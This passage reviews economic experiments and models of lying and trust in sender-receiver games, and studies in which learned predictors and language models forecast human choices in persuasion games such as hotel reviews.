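All five models can produce sales where equilibrium predicts none, so sales figures alone are not enough to choose between them. The table lists observations that distinguish the models better.

| Model | Assumption it drops | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of lying | only the stated payoffs matter | sellers admit bad products even to a computer that buys everything they call "high", and lie more when a sale is worth more |
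| Limited steps of reasoning | beliefs about others are correct | customers' mistakes disappear when they learn the seller's actual rule |
| Quantal response | players always choose the best option | mistakes remain when customers know the rule, but expensive ones are rarer than cheap ones |
| Coarse categories | players know how behaviour varies with the situation | mistakes disappear when customers see the lie rate for each round instead of the average |
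| Suspicion of empty messages | customers are sure of the announced rule | customers leave after a run of bad purchases, and come back if they can see the quality of goods they declined |

In Wilson and Vespa's basic treatment, senders sometimes admitted a bad state. The accuracy of their "invest" messages implies that they almost never said "don't invest" when the state was good. Random errors would have occurred in both states, so noise alone cannot explain the honesty. The senders may have disliked lying or hoped for a reward.

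A fixed dislike of lying does not fit all the evidence either. In one version of their Paris experiment, Ettinger and Jehiel let senders lie as often as they liked, and 46 per cent of their messages were false. A sender indifferent to honesty would lie about half the time in that game, so the senders showed little sign of preferring the truth. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest this is because the players' interests were directly opposed. If so, the dislike of lying depends on the relationship between the players, and a model must specify how in order to predict play in a new game.

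### Coarse categories in the Paris experiment

Ettinger and Jehiel explain their results with an *analogy-based sequential equilibrium*, in which some players reason in coarse categories and others are fully rational. A coarse receiver assumes that human senders lie at random half the time. This mistake produces the trusting pattern. A coarse sender does not see that his messages affect later trust, so he might as well lie at random half the time. A rational sender exploits coarse receivers with the deceptive tactic, sending four true messages and then a lie.

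Ettinger and Jehiel set the share of rational players at one quarter among both senders and receivers. All the rational senders then use the tactic, and so does one coarse sender in 32, by luck. The total is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/32, or about 27 per cent, close to the observed 28. They chose the quarter to match this figure, so the test of the model is how receivers behave. If a quarter of receivers are rational, a quarter should turn cautious in the fifth period, and about that many did. The model also predicts that these receivers earn 80 points more than the trusting ones over the first five periods, and the observed gap was about that size.

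The model predicts that the tactic stays just as common when only one sender in ten is a computer, and when the fifth period counts ten times as much. The rate hardly changed in the first case, although ordinary equilibrium predicts a change, but in the second it fell to about the level that ordinary equilibrium predicts.

Neither theory explains how people played the version that stopped after the fifth period. Ordinary equilibrium predicts the same first five periods as in the long game, and the coarse model predicts only a small difference. Senders used the deceptive tactic 5 per cent of the time, roughly the rate that coin tosses would produce. Ettinger and Jehiel say they have no good explanation. People may choose a different way of thinking in a shorter game, but if so, the share of coarse reasoners is not fixed across games.

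### An equilibrium agent against a fitted one

A more practical test is to compare how well agents influence people when they use an equilibrium strategy and when they use a model of human behaviour. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) surveys automated agents, including some for information disclosure games. In these games, each side knows something the other does not, and the agent tries to steer a person's choice with truthful but possibly incomplete information.

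One agent followed the equilibrium strategy and treated the person as fully rational. The other used a quantal response model that assumes a person adds up the weighted features of each option and usually picks the option with the highest total. Researchers had fitted this model, including the weights people give to each feature, to data on people's choices.

In a game about choosing a road, the agent with the fitted model earned significantly more than the equilibrium agent, but in a game about selling sandwiches it had no significant advantage. Kraus suggests that the payoffs explain the difference. People in the sandwich game were trying to make a profit, so assuming that they maximise money was roughly right. In the road game the scores stood for time, which people may find harder to maximise. The two games also differed in other ways, so this is still a hypothesis. A version of the road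 game with a price on each minute would test it more directly.

Kraus's equilibrium agents did poorly in most negotiation games. In a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain, for example, the agent kept proposing the same agreement, which frustrated the people negotiating with it, and the talks often ended without a deal. Kraus suggests that equilibrium agents do better in persuasion because the person makes only one choice there, rather than the many choices a negotiation requires. If so, equilibrium should predict less well when a receiver decides ten or twenty times and remembers what happened.

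### Learned models of the hotel game

The first models trained on people's choices in the hotel game date from 2022. Apel and colleagues tried several machine-learning methods for predicting whether a traveller would accept. Raifer and colleagues used such predictions in an automatic expert, which simulated possible continuations of the game before choosing a review. Later work tried to predict how people would respond to an expert whose strategy the model had never seen.

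*Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (2025) tests models that predict human choices, using 87,204 decisions by 245 people in the phone-app games against scripted experts. There were 12 scripts in two sets of six. One script always sent the best review. Another sent the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one. A third sent the best review if the traveller had accepted the last hotel, and an average one otherwise. The models learned from 210 people who faced one set, then predicted the choices of 35 people who faced the other.

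The researchers added artificial travellers to the training data. Each of these mixes three simple rules:

- accept if the expert's reviews gave an accurate picture of the hotels in the last few rounds;
- accept if the review reads like a score of 8 or more, as judged by a language model;
- decide at random.

The artificial traveller also has a small chance of simply making the right decision, which grows each round whatever the expert does. At the rate of improvement that worked best, this chance reaches only about 4 per cent by the end of a ten-round game.

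The best model, a neural network that processes the rounds in order, predicted 82.6 per cent of choices correctly when trained on data from people alone, 83.6 per cent when artificial travellers were added, and 78.6 per cent when trained only on artificial travellers. The modest gain from adding artificial travellers came in the hard cases, the 15 per cent or so where copies of the model with different random starting points disagreed. Accuracy there rose from 53.7 to 60.8 per cent.

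When the researchers removed the growing chance of a right decision, the artificial travellers neither helped nor harmed prediction. Travellers with that growing chance and no other rule gave only 29 per cent of the full benefit. The rule about past accuracy and the rule about the review's wording each gave about 70 per cent when used alone. Learning, trust and language therefore all seem to matter for prediction, and the simplified game in which Apel and colleagues found their equilibrium leaves out all three.

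The study does not compare these models with equilibrium, which would be hard to do because the experts followed scripts instead of choosing their best strategy. A fairer comparison would be with a rational traveller who learns which script she faces, but nobody has included one.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

In *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) had language models play the travellers and trained predictors on their choices. They gave the models different characters, such as an optimist or someone who cares about the room. A predictor trained on at least 512 artificial players from the best language model forecast people's choices more accurately than one trained on 110 real people, and with 4,096 artificial players it was right 79 per cent of the time. However, these predictors' probabilities were less reliable. A predictor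 trained on a mixture of artificial and real players was both more accurate and better calibrated than one trained on the 110 people alone.

The same study separates the influence of the current review from that of past rounds. A predictor trained on artificial players who considered only the review's tone was right about 76.6 per cent of the time, so the wording seems to account for most of what can be predicted about people's choices. Against the honest script, training on these players gave the best predictions. This fits the theory, because a traveller who trusts an honest expert only has to read the review. Against the other scripts, players who also responded to history generally made better training data. A language model's choices were less useful for predicting people when it could see only the last one or two rounds.

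Shapira and colleagues repeated the exercise with human buyers in GLEE. A predictor trained on 1,024 games between language models beat one trained on 72 games with human buyers, at least when it was given four or more past rounds. In these data, decisions to buy outnumbered refusals by almost 12 to 1, so always predicting "buy" would be right 92 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore scored each predictor on how well it ranked purchases above refusals, rather than on accuracy.

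### Before and after preference training

Developers first train a language model to continue text, and then usually train it further towards answers that human judges prefer. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tests which version predicts people better. It compares 120 pairs of openly available models, each pair made up of a model before and after this further training, on 10,050 human decisions in repeated games. Buyers in GLEE's persuasion game made 3,180 of these decisions. The researchers gave each model the game so far and compared the probability it assigned to "yes" with what the person did.

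In the persuasion game, the version without preference training predicted better in 32 pairs and the trained version in 4. Filters excluded the other 84 pairs because one version put too little probability on the permitted answers or because neither version predicted people even moderately well. Without the filters, the version without preference training still predicted better in most pairs, but by a smaller majority, 87 to 33. The pairs are not independent, since some share the same trained model and 32 of the 120 come from the Qwen family. No pair passed the filters for buyers who stay for only one round, so the result covers only long-run buyers.

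The advantage depended on having earlier rounds to draw on. From the second round on, the versions without preference training won 31 to 8. In the first round, the trained versions won 30 to 23, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence that trained versions do better without earlier rounds is clearer in other games. They won 57 to 14 on one-round games with two players and two options each, and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. However, the detailed results for the one-round games list correlations close to zero for both versions of every model, which is hard to reconcile with a clear win for either.

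Shapira and colleagues argue that preference training pushes a model towards behaviour that people approve of and away from what people do. People in repeated games bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, and judges do not reward such answers. In the one-round games, by contrast, people's choices correlated with equilibrium at 0.62, and the trained models were closer to equilibrium than the other models. Equilibrium therefore predicted people fairly well in these simple games, which may be why the trained models did too.

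The winning models were still weak predictors of individual purchases. The best correlation in the persuasion game was below 0.4, so even the best model accounted for less than a sixth of the variation in what buyers did. The correlations for the two versions of a model often differed by only about 0.1.

### What accurate prediction leaves unexplained

A model can predict human choices well without matching how people think, so the better forecasts in the 2025 hotel study don't show that people mix the three rules. Artificial travellers that used only the review's wording and the growing chance of a right decision resembled people more closely than the full mixture did, but the full mixture produced better training data. The researchers suspect that its random choices, which match nothing in human behaviour, made the trained model less sensitive to quirks in the data.

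A traveller's past decisions may help predict her next one because she is rewarding or punishing the expert, but they also show what kind of person she is. After she accepts five hotels in a row, a model can forecast a sixth acceptance even if her trust in the expert has not changed. An experimenter could separate these explanations by randomly varying what travellers see of the expert's record and measuring how their next choices change.

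These studies also predict only the receiver's decisions. A platform could use such a model to choose the messages that sell best, and Shapira and colleagues found that, of their six scripts, the one that always sent the best review sold the most hotels. But if many experts did this, travellers would see different messages and might stop believing them, and the model's data would be out of date. Equilibrium describes where experts and travellers could end up after adjusting to each other, which a model of the receiver alone cannot predict.

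The learned models also cover only changes like those in their data. The hardest test in the hotel studies changed the expert's script but kept ten rounds, seven reviews and the same payoffs. If a site replaced individual reviews with a single rating, a predictor trained on the old site would have no relevant examples. A theory of payoffs and beliefs gives a prediction in advance, though perhaps a wrong one. A model with a few interpretable quantities, such as a cost of lying or a share of coarse reasoners, could do the same if those quantities stayed constant from game to game, but Ettinger and Jehiel's five-period version suggests they may not.
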